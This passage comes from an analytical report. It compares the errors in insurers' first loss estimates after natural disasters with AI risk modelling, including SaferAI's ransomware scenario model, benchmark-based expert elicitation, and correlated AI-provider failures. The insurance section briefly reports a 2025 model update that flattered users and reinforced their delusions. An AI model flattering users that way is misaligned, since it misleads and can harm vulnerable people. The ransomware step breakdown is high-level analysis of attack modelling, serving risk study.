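| Hurricane Maria, 2017 | $29.5bn | 0.47 | 1.31 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1 of 2 |
| California wildfires, October 2017 | $11.0bn | 1.19 | 1.57 | | 1.37 | 0 of 2 |
| Typhoon Jebi, 2018 | $13.0bn | 3.82 | 3.06 | | 3.42 | 0 of 2 |
| Hurricane Ian, 2022 | $49.4bn | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1 of 2 |
| Hurricane Helene, 2024 | $15.3bn | 1.80 | 1.39 | | 1.58 | 0 of 2 |
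| Hurricane Milton, 2024 | $17.1bn | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0 of 2 |
| Los Angeles wildfires, 2025 | $28bn | 0.89 | 1.12 | | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
| Average | | | | | 1.14 | 6 of 16 |

The average bias is 1.14, much smaller than the 1.6 from the famous cases, and it would be 0.99 without Typhoon Jebi. With only nine events, a standard 95% interval for the bias runs from about 0.75 to 1.7, so the sample doesn't show whether the estimates are too high, too low, or unbiased on average.

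The typical estimate was too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Of the 22 estimates, 13 were within a factor of 1.5 of the later loss and 17 were within a factor of 2. If a firm estimates $20 billion for the next disaster, this record suggests roughly a 60% chance that the loss will be between $13 billion and $30 billion, and roughly a 75% chance that it will be between $10 billion and $40 billion.

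Only six of the 16 published ranges contained the later loss, so a user who treated the ends of a range as limits would have been wrong in most cases.

The nine events are not a complete list, since Hurricanes Michael and Ida and the European floods of July 2021 would also meet the selection rule. For Ida, The Insurer's *Recent loss creep trend highlights potential for Ida to top $30bn* reported a first PCS figure of $26 billion, close to the midpoint of AIR's estimate at the time. The midpoint of RMS's estimate was $31 billion. By January 2024 the total was $36 billion, including federal flood claims, so the ratio is at most 1.4 for AIR and 1.2 for RMS. Adding Ida at these ratios would raise the average bias only from 1.14 to 1.15.

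No single disaster dominated the first half of 2026, according to Verisk, which described an accumulation of losses from smaller, more frequent events.

### Harvey and Irma: matching the coverage and the date

Harvey, which flooded much of the Houston area, needs two settled losses because, as Artemis notes, RMS counted federal flood claims and AIR did not. Dividing the private loss of $17.1 billion by the midpoint of RMS's $25 billion to $35 billion estimate would give a ratio of 0.57, making the estimate look nearly twice too high. The loss including the federal programme was $30 billion, which equals that midpoint.

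Irma shows how much a model's measured error can depend on the date of the loss figure. AIR first estimated United States losses at $20 billion to $40 billion, and soon narrowed the range to $25 billion to $35 billion. In Carrier Management (2017), Clark used Irma as evidence that 25 years of modelling had not made traditional hurricane models more accurate. In early October 2017 Florida's insurance department had counted only $4.6 billion of losses, and the PCS figure was also much lower than AIR's.

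PCS estimated Irma's insured losses at $18 billion, cut that to $15 billion in January 2018, and raised it to $19.5 billion in May, according to the accounting firm BDO. Claims in Florida alone had reached $17.4 billion by January 2020, and Artemis reported that the industry's total might be $25 billion to $28 billion. AIR's ratio was 0.5 in January 2018, 0.65 in May, and about 0.9 two years later. The estimate that Clark had cited as a failure turned out to be one of AIR's best, though KCC's own estimate of $25 billion was slightly closer.

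Willis Towers Watson drew the same early conclusion in May 2018, when it told actuaries that first estimates for Harvey, Irma and Maria had been overstated. Flandro's exception for 2017 also dates from 2018. But insurers' losses from all three hurricanes kept growing, and according to BDO those from Harvey and Irma were still rising 450 days after landfall.

The table omits RMS's estimate for Irma because no later total has the same coverage. The estimate also included losses in the Caribbean, which AIR Worldwide (2017) expected to be $7 billion to $15 billion.

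### Jebi: the largest miss

The ratio for Jebi is worse than Katrina's. AIR Worldwide (2018) estimated $2.3 billion to $4.5 billion, and RMS (2018) estimated $3 billion to $5.5 billion. The reinsurer Munich Re kept its estimate of the industry's loss at $9 billion for more than a year, then raised it by 44% in one step, according to Artemis' *Munich Re lifts Jebi industry loss to $13bn*. Swiss Re's estimate was $13.3 billion.

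RMS had left out damage to infrastructure, ports and ships' hulls, as well as claims-handling costs and contingent business interruption, Insurance Journal reported. Those omissions can explain part of the gap. But the loss was more than twice the top of RMS's range, and the earlier earthquake and the later typhoon also raised costs by straining Osaka's repairers.

A sales director at RMS later blamed the media for expecting modelled losses to include things the models did not cover. In Intelligent Insurer's *RMS' modelling grows broader following Typhoon Jebi, says Asia director* (2019), he said that, beginning with Typhoon Faxai in 2019, RMS added non-modelled losses to its published estimates, which could include cars, specialist insurance, business interruption and feedback from insurers. RMS's ratios before and after Jebi therefore measure different things, and a later ratio closer to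 1 may come from a larger allowance for non-modelled losses, without any improvement in the model.

A rule based only on the estimates would have excluded Jebi, because none of its estimates came near $10 billion. A rule based only on settled losses would still have included Milton and Helene, but in general it would include underestimated events like Jebi and exclude comparable overestimated ones.

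### Ian, Helene and Milton

Hurricane Ian struck south-west Florida in September 2022 with winds of 150 miles an hour. According to Carrier Management, estimates from the following weeks put the insured loss, excluding federal flood claims, at $63 billion (KCC), $42 billion to $57 billion (Verisk) and $53 billion to $74 billion (RMS). *PCS Ian loss estimate inches up but remains sub-$50bn*, in Insurance Insider ILS, reports PCS's later figure of $49.4 billion, almost exactly the midpoint of Verisk's range.

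The same collection includes estimates from two rating agencies that do not build catastrophe models. Fitch first estimated $25 billion to $40 billion and S&P estimated $30 billion to $40 billion, which were too low by factors of 1.5 and 1.4. All three modelling firms did better. RMS and KCC were too high by a factor of about 1.3, and Verisk was almost exactly right. One storm is not enough to rank forecasters, but a baseline for models would be more useful if it also recorded how far off people without a model were.

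Using the wrong settled loss for Ian would greatly change the error ratios. *Hurricane Ian Information*, from the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation, gives $22.2 billion, less than half the PCS figure. That total covers only Florida claims from insurers that report to the state, and the office has not audited it. Verisk's ratio would be 0.45 against that total.

Hurricane Helene came ashore in northern Florida in September 2024 and flooded towns as far away as western North Carolina. Verisk (2024) estimated insured losses of $6 billion to $11 billion, excluding federal flood claims. Moody's estimated $8 billion to $14 billion, according to Fortune (2024). PCS raised its figure from $12.8 billion to $14.6 billion in February 2025 (Singh, 2025, *PCS increases Hurricane Helene loss number 14% to $14.6bn*) and later to $15.3 billion, above both ranges. An updated estimate from Cotality, formerly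 CoreLogic, was $10.5 billion to $17.5 billion, a range that includes $15.3 billion.

Hurricane Milton struck Florida two weeks after Helene, and the same firms' loss estimates were far too high. Verisk (2024) estimated $30 billion to $50 billion, mostly from wind. KCC estimated close to $36 billion (Claims Journal's *Verisk Estimates Insured Losses for Hurricane Milton at Between $30B and $50B*, 2024), and Moody's estimated $22 billion to $36 billion (The Royal Gazette's *Losses update for Helene and Milton between $30bn and $50bn*).

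PCS first estimated Hurricane Milton's losses at $5 billion, and by January 2025 had raised that to $17.2 billion (Singh, 2025, *PCS Milton loss estimate rises 15% to $17.2bn*). Its latest estimate is $17.1 billion (Insurance Insider, *PCS cuts its Hurricane Milton loss estimate to $17.1bn*), which is about half the average first estimate.

Moody's also published a combined range for the two storms, which it lowered from $35–55 billion to $30–50 billion. The combined PCS total of $32.4 billion is inside the revised range, although each storm's loss was outside Moody's range for that storm. The combined range therefore makes Moody's look accurate, much as RMS's total for Tohoku looked better than its parts.

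Adjusting the estimates for Milton by the error from Helene would have made them worse. Multiplying Verisk's midpoint of $40 billion by Helene's ratio of 1.58 would have raised it to $63 billion, when the loss was $17 billion. The record supports widening the range around a new estimate much better than it supports moving the estimate up or down.

JLT Re's distinction between wind and water could justify a separate correction for floods. First estimates were too low on average for Harvey and Helene, the two hurricanes in the table best known for rain flooding, and too high for Milton. But they were also too high for Ian, which brought more than 15 feet of storm surge, according to the broker Gallagher Re. Someone who wants to test the distinction should sort storms by how much of the damage was expected at landfall to come from water. Sorting them afterwards, by whether water losses surprised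 people, would put the underestimates in the water group by definition.

### The Los Angeles fires of 2025

The Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed more than 16,000 structures in January 2025. Verisk initially estimated insured property losses of $28 billion to $35 billion, and Moody's estimated $20 billion to $30 billion (Recamara, *Secondary perils take the lead*). The actuarial firm Milliman estimated $25.2 billion to $39.4 billion from state inspectors' damage data on individual structures (Scott, Alvarado and Quiñonez, 2025, *Industry insured losses for Los Angeles wildfires*).

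More than a year later, the totals still disagreed.

| Source | What it counts | Total | Ratio to Verisk's midpoint | Ratio to Moody's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's insurance department, March 2026 | Claims paid so far | $23.9bn | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Verisk, reported April 2026 | Estimated insured loss | $28bn | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| Swiss Re, 2026 | Estimated insured loss | Almost $40bn | 1.27 | 1.60 |

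The first figure adds the insured losses on homes, commercial property and cars in the California Department of Insurance's *Insured Losses from the 2025 Palisades and Eaton Wildfires* (2026). It is close to a minimum, because insurers had made at least one payment on 98% of home claims but will pay more on some of them. The second figure comes from Risk & Insurance's *Claim Volumes Fell Across Most Lines in 2025* (2026) and the third from Carbon Brief.

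The main table uses Verisk's $28 billion because it lies between the other two totals, but Verisk also made one of the estimates under test. If Swiss Re's total is right, the event average rises from 1.00 to 1.43, the pooled bias rises from 1.14 to 1.18, and neither firm's range contained the loss. The fires should stay in the baseline as provisional until the totals converge.

Demand surge does not explain the disagreement. Verisk found that rebuilding costs rose 4.2% around Los Angeles in the first quarter of 2025 and 1.7% across California. That difference would add well under $1 billion to a $28 billion loss.

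### Whether estimates have improved

The typical miss in first estimates was a factor of 1.6 for the three famous disasters, 1.55 for the five events of 2017 and 2018, and 1.4 for the four since 2022. This decline is weak evidence of steady progress, because people remember the first three disasters for being surprises, and Jebi alone accounts for most of the middle figure. Without Jebi, the typical miss for 2017 and 2018 was a factor of under 1.3, smaller than for the recent events.

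The direction of the errors has changed more clearly. All seven first estimates for Andrew, Katrina and Tohoku were too low. Of the ten since 2022, three were too low, six were too high, and Verisk's for Ian was right. Modellers now include storm surge and more of the costs they underestimated in 2005, and some may be adding too much for the average event.

Clark also complained in 2017 that the ranges were getting wider. Some have been narrower since then. The top of AIR's first range for Katrina was 2.2 times the bottom, whereas the top of Verisk's was 1.4 times the bottom for Ian and 1.7 times for Milton. But narrower ranges are only an improvement if they still contain the loss, and only three of eight ranges since 2022 have done so.

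Large single disasters are also a shrinking part of the problem. Naik reports that models still have significant blind spots for tornadoes, hailstorms and floods. Moody's estimated that severe thunderstorms cost US insurers more than $45 billion in 2025, the third year in a row above that level. No hurricane struck the country that year. Ian is the only event in the main table that cost more. The thunderstorm losses come from dozens of separate storms, most of them too small to meet a $10 billion threshold, so this baseline cannot measure how well models handle them.

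### Errors in yearly probabilities

All these ratios come from the estimate test, which does not check the yearly probabilities that insurers need when they buy reinsurance.

Suppose a model gives a $20 billion hurricane a yearly probability of 1%, which adds $200 million to the average annual loss. If the storm would actually cost 1.5 times as much, it should add $300 million. If the cost is right but the true yearly probability is 4%, it should add $800 million, and if both errors occur, it should add $1.2 billion. The baseline of 1.5 covers the error in cost but not the error in probability.

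The two errors can be very different for the same firm and the same disaster. RMS's estimate for Harvey matched the later loss, but its model gave the inland flood losses in Texas a return period of about 1,000 years, according to *Lessons Learned from Cat Events in 2017* (Waters 2018). If the true return period is 100 years, such a flood is about ten times as likely in a given decade. But this comparison picks out Texas because it flooded, so the evidence against the model is weaker than it looks.

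Disagreement between models gives a minimum for how wrong some of them must be. *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke of five hurricane models in Florida. The 95% confidence bands for the 100-year wind loss ran from $33 billion to $192 billion, a factor of nearly six.

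Reinsurers disagreed by as much about losses that had already happened. S&P found that their estimates of the return period of their 2017 losses ranged from under 10 years to 60 years, according to Intelligent Insurer's *2017 cat losses revealed 'surprising' differences in reinsurers' exposures* (2018). S&P's own estimate for the three hurricanes was close to 40 years. Some of this spread is legitimate because reinsurers insure different property.

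Direct tests of models against many years of claims are rare because modellers publish so little. Dusseau and colleagues tested the flood models that the federal flood programme uses to set prices. They adjusted the programme's claims from 1978 to 2024 for inflation and growth in the number of policies, then divided the yearly average by the total cover. Actual losses came to $1.74 a year for every $1,000 of cover. The average of the models by Verisk, KatRisk and RMS was $1.80, less than 4% higher.

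This is the models' best result in the record, but it depends on the years chosen. From 2000 to 2024 the actual rate was $2.37, which would make the models' estimates about a quarter too low. The longer period includes many quiet years before Katrina, and Dusseau and colleagues note that it understates present risk because it can't include losses in places where nobody had yet built. A 47-year average is also weak evidence about a 500-year flood.

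Models outside that group differed much more. Dusseau and colleagues found that KCC's flood model for Florida gave losses about one-thirteenth of those from other models, and that a model from the climate-data firm First Street gave losses about twice as high as others nationwide. No pair of first estimates in the main table differed by more than a factor of three. So a firm whose estimates after a flood are usually within a factor of 1.5 can still be wrong by several times that factor about average annual flood losses.

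## What AI risk models estimate and what can be checked

No catastrophe caused by AI has yet produced settled claims to compare with a modelled loss. AI risk models therefore have to combine scenarios, tests of AI systems and expert judgement to estimate how likely and how large such a loss might be.

SaferAI published one of the more detailed examples of AI risk modelling in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a general six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack.

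### From a scenario to a yearly cost

The modellers first choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. The method paper counts 560 possible combinations, and the cyber report models nine, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The modellers dropped combinations that were unrealistic or nearly identical, and kept only those in which they expected AI to help the attacker noticeably. These nine scenarios therefore can't show how AI affects cyber crime in general.

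The next step is to break each scenario into factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one scenario, about ten criminals attack a company of 75 to 250 employees with ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They break in through unpatched software, copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the previous step succeeded. The modellers put the chance of spreading through the network at 65%, of collecting the data at 90%, of keeping contact with the criminals' own servers at 90% and of encrypting the files at 80%. Together, these four steps have a 42% chance of success. Including the chances of breaking in and completing the remaining steps reduces the total to 6.4%.

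In the third step, the modellers estimate each factor for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. For ransomware, they estimated that about 700 criminal affiliates rent ransomware from its developers, and assumed that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They assumed that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of the groups that do so both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups.

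| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of success | | 6.4% | |
| Damage per success | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m |

The low and high figures are the modellers' 5th and 95th percentiles, and the damage row is the sum of their separate figures for ransom and recovery costs. Multiplying the most likely values gives $102 million a year. With the chance of success held at 6.4%, the low values give less than $2 million and the high values about $2.4 billion.

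Multiplying the most likely values also understates the average, because the ranges extend further upwards than downwards. The modellers' formula for an average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Using the table's low and high figures as the ends of the range gives averages of 13.5 groups, 229 attempts and $0.92 million of damage. The estimated yearly harm rises to about $180 million, 1.8 times the simple product. Using averages instead of most likely values therefore changes the result by more than a factor of 1.5, the typical error in post-event estimates of natural disasters.

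### From test scores to extra harm

To estimate what AI adds, the modellers used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to measure what an AI system can do. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. Neither tests deception or bargaining, so the modellers had to link ransom negotiation to Cybench, which they chose partly because it includes cryptography puzzles.

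They then asked security experts to connect the scores to the factors. A typical question was how likely a group would be to break in if it used an AI system that could reliably solve every task up to a certain difficulty. The modellers invited 43 experts, and nine took part. Each made as many as 50 estimates (ten factors at five levels of difficulty), discussed them with the others and then revised them.

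The experts did this for only one scenario, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, the modellers used an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to answer as five different security specialists. On the ransomware scenario, which the AI also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of its counts and costs were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total harm were in some cases more than ten times higher than the AI's.

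The last step is to combine the estimates by simulation. The program picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. Using one expert's ranges for all the factors in each round preserves any general pessimism or optimism that expert has.

With the best AI systems of late 2025, the estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues trace part of the fall to the shape of the ranges, though the simulated experts had argued that AI tools might hinder attackers. For example, if the original range for a factor is 1 to 40, with 10 most likely, its average is 13.5. If an AI estimator keeps the 10 but gives a range of 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The estimated harm then drops by about a quarter, although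 the most likely value is unchanged.

The cyber report warns against basing decisions on its exact numbers, and its description of current AI is already out of date. When it was written, the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. The cyber report's hypothetical setting, in which AI solves every task in both benchmarks, is probably the better guide today.

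### An average without a curve

The simulation's output looks like an exceedance probability curve, but it gives a range for the average yearly harm because the experts gave ranges for average values. An average of $100 million a year could come from $100 million of damage every year or from a $10 billion disaster once a century. The steady pattern is more realistic for ransomware against small companies, but the rare disaster matters more for an attack on a power grid, and the average doesn't show it.

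Both SaferAI papers acknowledge that extreme losses need separate modeling, and the method paper says that its current approach probably underestimates total risk where such losses matter. The approach also treats the number of attackers and their chance of success as unrelated, although easier attacks should attract more criminals. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, 5 groups succeed 3% of the time, and in the other, 15 groups succeed 10% of the time. Multiplying the averages (10 groups and 6.5%) gives 0.65 successes per round of attempts, but the true average is 0.825, or 27% more.

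### Networks and written scenarios

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares SaferAI's method with an earlier proposal by some of the same authors. Both use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on the items leading into it. SaferAI uses its network mainly to represent a chain of steps. The earlier proposal uses one to represent how AI capabilities, attackers and defences affect each other, and to estimate the probability that a threat has crossed a limit at which a government or company should act.

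A more detailed network can include defenders, whose behaviour SaferAI's models hold fixed, but it needs many more numbers. A two-state variable with five two-state causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and one with ten such causes needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them by judgement. Standard networks also cannot represent loops, such as attackers responding to a new defence and defenders responding in turn.

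Both approaches start from scenarios that somebody has already thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses on finding the missing ones. It proposes that one team regularly write detailed accounts of possible AI disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating this process identifies events that nobody had imagined, so that models can include them. The magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake was a missing event of this kind.

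The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the weight of explosive and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues would add a probability, which would make the exercise more useful for pricing but much harder to check, because the underwriters would have no claims to base the probability on.

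Their mathematical analysis favours keeping the writers and underwriters independent, which seems sensible because someone who has spent weeks on a vivid story may come to think it likely. They also expect the exercise to restrain exaggerated fears, because a detailed story has to hold up when an underwriter tries to price it.

### Insurers and shared AI providers

Insurers worry more about many clients' AI systems failing together than about any one client's system failing. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. A flaw in one model, or a deliberate change to it, could reach every product that depends on it. In 2025 OpenAI updated a model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions.

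Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million loss from an AI failure. The average annual loss is $50 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer will pay more than $100 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clients rely on one provider that fails on average once a century, the average annual loss is still $50 million, but the insurer pays $5 billion in a year when the provider fails and nothing in other years.

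Real dependence is somewhere in between. Trout and colleagues note that most software developers keep a backup model from another provider and that each provider runs several families of models. But backups would not help against a flaw common to all models, or a court ruling that made every AI developer liable for the same kind of harm. Large numbers of AI systems from different companies could also set each other off, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes.

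Insurers do not yet have catastrophe models for these losses. They exclude large outages at AI providers from some policies and limit others to tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues want modelling firms to write AI disaster scenarios with estimated losses at return periods such as 100 and 250 years, as Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge have done for cyber attacks. Insurers would need to record which AI providers, cloud companies and data sources each client uses, which Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks systematically. After Tohoku, insurers lacked the same kind of information about their clients' suppliers.

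Much of the exposure is also in policies that never mention AI. Professional liability or cyber policies may cover an AI system's mistakes because nobody excluded them, and their prices do not reflect the risk. An insurer with such policies cannot even calculate its maximum loss by adding up the policy limits, because it does not know which policies to count.

Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers price AI risks using AI test results as a substitute for claims history. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the market growing. They point out that by the 1970s insurers were rating the risk of nuclear accidents accurately despite having little data, with help from their own engineers and inspections. But reactors changed slowly, while Trout and colleagues themselves say the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months.

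The 22 experts at the workshop behind the paper by Jackson and colleagues were less confident about tests. They broadly agreed that a benchmark can indicate whether an AI system has an ability, but is little help in estimating how often people will use it to cause harm or what the harm will cost, both of which an underwriter needs to know.

### Substitutes for outcomes

According to Jackson and colleagues, the central difficulty is that nobody can show a model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but the purpose of these models is to prevent those outcomes. Poor records make the comparison hard even for cyber attacks. Jackson and colleagues discuss four partial substitutes for it.

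Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and seeing how far the result moves. In SaferAI's formula, doubling any factor doubles the harm, so the most uncertain factor can change the result most. In the ransomware example, the high value for the number of groups is 40 times the low one, while the high values for attempts and damage are each less than 7 times the low ones. An analyst with limited time should therefore study the number of groups first. But across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Sensitivity analysis can show where better data would help, but it cannot reveal a missing factor or a range that is wrong at both ends.

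Modellers can also check whether the ranking of causes stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. They can measure each cause's share with Shapley values, which divide a total among the things that produced it. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, their chance of success by 2 and the damage by 1.2, so the harm rises 3.6 times. Dividing the logarithm of each multiplier by the sum of the three gives 32% for attackers, 54% for success and 14% for damage. If a second group of experts also ranks success first, a defender has a better reason to focus on reducing attackers' chance of success, even if the two groups disagree about the total increase in harm.

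Agreement among experts is weak evidence if they start from the same belief, as the four scientists behind the RMS hurricane rates did. One AI model simulated all five specialists in SaferAI's work, and their estimates varied less than the humans' did. Jackson and colleagues add that AI systems are estimating the risk from systems like themselves, so their errors may be systematic.

Controlled trials of single steps provide evidence from outside the model. Researchers give some volunteers, but not others, access to an AI system, set them all the same task, and compare success rates. The results can show that a modeller's prediction of the difference was wrong, and Murray and colleagues plan to register such predictions before trials begin.

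Trials need to be fairly large to be useful. If AI raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, a trial needs roughly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Researchers also cannot recruit state hackers to attack real targets, or test AI systems that do not exist yet. A trial of how often people succeed at breaking in does not measure how many criminals will try. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, it will be harder to find a comparison group that works without it.

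The last substitute is a log of assumptions, with the evidence for each one and a note of what would overturn it. For example, SaferAI's average ransom of $550,000 comes from multiplying a 2025 figure of $106,000 by the ratio of the average to the median in an earlier survey. With a log, anyone would know to recalculate it when a new survey appears. The workshop participants wanted updates to follow events like this, as well as new AI models and new kinds of attack, rather than a fixed schedule. A log helps people find outdated assumptions, but a recent, well-documented assumption can still be wrong.

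SaferAI also tested one of its human reviewers, a security expert, by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities it sent them, along with the reasons for those three. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch gross errors, but the test involved only one person, and a reviewer cannot catch a mistake that they also believe.

### Running the three tests on AI risk models

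Some of the tests used for natural disasters also work for ordinary cyber attacks, which happen often enough to leave records.

| Test | Ordinary attacks, such as ransomware | Catastrophes that have not occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Curve test | Not with SaferAI's models, which give an average and no curve | Only as an upper limit on the yearly probability |
| Estimate test | Yes, using the reported costs of real attacks | No |
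| Average test | Yes, roughly, using yearly totals | No |

A record with no attacks can still be evidence against a high estimate. The method paper notes that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on that risk. If a model gave some kind of attack a 10% chance each year, the chance of 30 years without one would be 4%. At 1% a year it would be 74%, and at 0.1% it would be 97%, so 30 years without an attack would count against the 10% estimate but barely help in choosing between the other two. Most of those years also came before AI could help an attacker much, so they put a tighter limit on the risk without AI than on the risk with it.

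To run the estimate test, a modeller could take a real ransomware attack, enter the victim's size and the kind of attack, and compare the modelled cost with the reported one. This checks only the damage factor. The settled figure is uncertain here too. SaferAI's sources for the average ransom paid by companies of all sizes range from about $550,000 to $3.9 million, partly because they cover different years and victims. A twofold difference between the modelled and reported costs could therefore come from the choice of source rather than an error in the model.

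The cyber report includes a simple version of the average test for ransom income. Its figures imply that each member of a ten-person group brings in about $200,000 a year. The modellers estimated that about 3,000 people do this kind of work, so their total income would be $600 million a year if they all earned that much. Chainalysis, a firm that analyses cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransom payments in 2024. That is about 1.4 times the modelled income, and a hurricane model that came this close to recorded losses would be considered respectable.

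But this comparison doesn't test the number of groups in the scenario, which is the most uncertain factor. The calculation multiplies income per person by the 3,000 people, so the number of groups cancels out. If there were 40 groups instead of ten, the scenario's yearly harm would rise from about $100 million to $400 million, but the implied ransom total would still be $600 million. The comparison also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage per attack, and it couldn't detect two errors that offset each other, such as twice as many attempts with half the chance of success. One of the inputs, the share of victims who pay, also came partly from Chainalysis.

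Yearly totals are even less informative about AI's contribution, because AI systems, defences and criminals' habits all change at once. Testing a prediction about a particular change is a better check. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks that both steal and encrypt data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see in their records. If AI reaches that level and the companies see no such increase, the modellers will have to revise their estimate of attempts per group.

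## How far the baseline carries over to deliberate attacks and AI

Nobody can yet measure the error in estimates of AI catastrophes, but the record of natural disasters suggests a minimum for it. The argument has six steps:

1. First estimates after recent natural disasters typically missed the later loss by a factor of 1.5, and most published ranges did not contain it.
2. Six weaknesses caused many of the large misses: omitted causes of loss, a cap on severity, defences that modellers assumed were sound, costs that grow with scale, hidden dependence, and poor exposure data.
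3. Models of deliberate attacks and of AI risk have the same six weaknesses.
4. They also face opponents who adapt, lack physical laws and long records, and describe a hazard that changes quickly.
5. They have no advantage large enough to make up for these problems.
6. Their errors should therefore be at least as large.

This reasoning can't show how much larger the errors should be. The fifth step is the easiest to dispute, because people can test, repair and insure AI systems in ways that have no equivalent for an earthquake.

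### Six shared weaknesses

In the table, "documented" means that someone has published evidence of the weakness in current models, tests or insurance policies. The weakness may not have caused a wrong estimate yet.

| Weakness | Natural example | Counterpart for attacks and AI | Evidence for the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted causes | The Tohoku tsunami | Attack scenarios that nobody has modelled | Documented |
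| Capped severity | A maximum magnitude of 8.3 | Tests that the newest AI systems mostly pass | Documented for the tests, conjecture for the losses |
| Defences assumed sound | The New Orleans floodwalls | Defenders who never change | Documented as an assumption, conjecture that it makes losses too low |
| Costs that grow with scale | Demand surge | Too few specialists to help many victims at once, and insurers withdrawing cover | Conjecture |
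| Hidden dependence | Factories that shared suppliers | Companies that share an AI provider | Documented, but the size of a joint loss is conjecture |
| Poor exposure data | Undervalued commercial buildings | Policies that may cover AI losses without mentioning AI | Documented |

AI risk models use scenarios much as hurricane models use a storm catalogue, but there is no agreed way to tell when a set of scenarios is large enough. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because the chosen scenarios cover only part of it. Carpenter and colleagues attribute part of the gap to what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Insurers did this before Andrew, when they assumed that the worst possible hurricane would cost $7 billion.

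For AI, the counterpart to the magnitude ceiling is a limit on what tests can measure. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote in January 2026 that its main set of tasks had relatively few that the newest systems could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the effect on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. METR put the horizon of one new system, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

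The maximum magnitude assumed in the earthquake model gave larger earthquakes a probability of zero. An AI benchmark that is too easy only leaves the upper limit of ability unknown, but it becomes a cap if a modeller treats a perfect score as the worst case. In the cyber models by Murray and colleagues, the highest level of AI ability is a system that solves every task in two benchmarks, so their estimates don't go beyond that level even if later systems are more capable.

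Most AI risk models also describe a likely attack on defenders who do not adapt, according to Jackson and colleagues. This resembles the assumption that the New Orleans floodwalls would hold. Models that made that assumption could only underestimate the risk from floodwall failure, but AI risk models can also overestimate risk, because a company can strengthen its defences after a modeller has described them.

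No data yet show that the cost of AI incidents grows faster than their number. This is plausible, because the specialists who investigate break-ins and restore systems could run short, as roofers do after a hurricane. Trout and colleagues describe a much larger effect, in which about $100 billion of direct damage sets off an economic slowdown that cuts GDP by several trillion dollars, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover. They cite terrorism insurance as a precedent, since its collapse after 11 September 2001 halted construction and grounded aviation.

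Reliance on shared AI providers is better documented. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, checked AI risks against six conditions a risk should meet to be privately insurable. False statements by a chatbot met all six. The failure of an AI provider that many insured companies use did not meet three of them, because the losses are not independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and no premium is likely to suit both buyer and insurer. Actuaries already have mathematical tools for joint losses of this kind. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), they lack the loss history needed to calibrate these tools and would have to borrow figures from cloud outages or faulty software releases.

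Leung and colleagues also compared 55 kinds of AI failure or misuse with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations on which they could find a position, 127 (28%) were unclear, meaning that the policy did not plainly cover or exclude the loss. They relied mostly on public material from insurers, regulators and the trade press, so the contracts themselves may read differently. Cyber coverage was similarly unclear until the NotPetya attack of 2017, after which Lloyd's required property reinsurance contracts to cover or exclude cyber losses explicitly.

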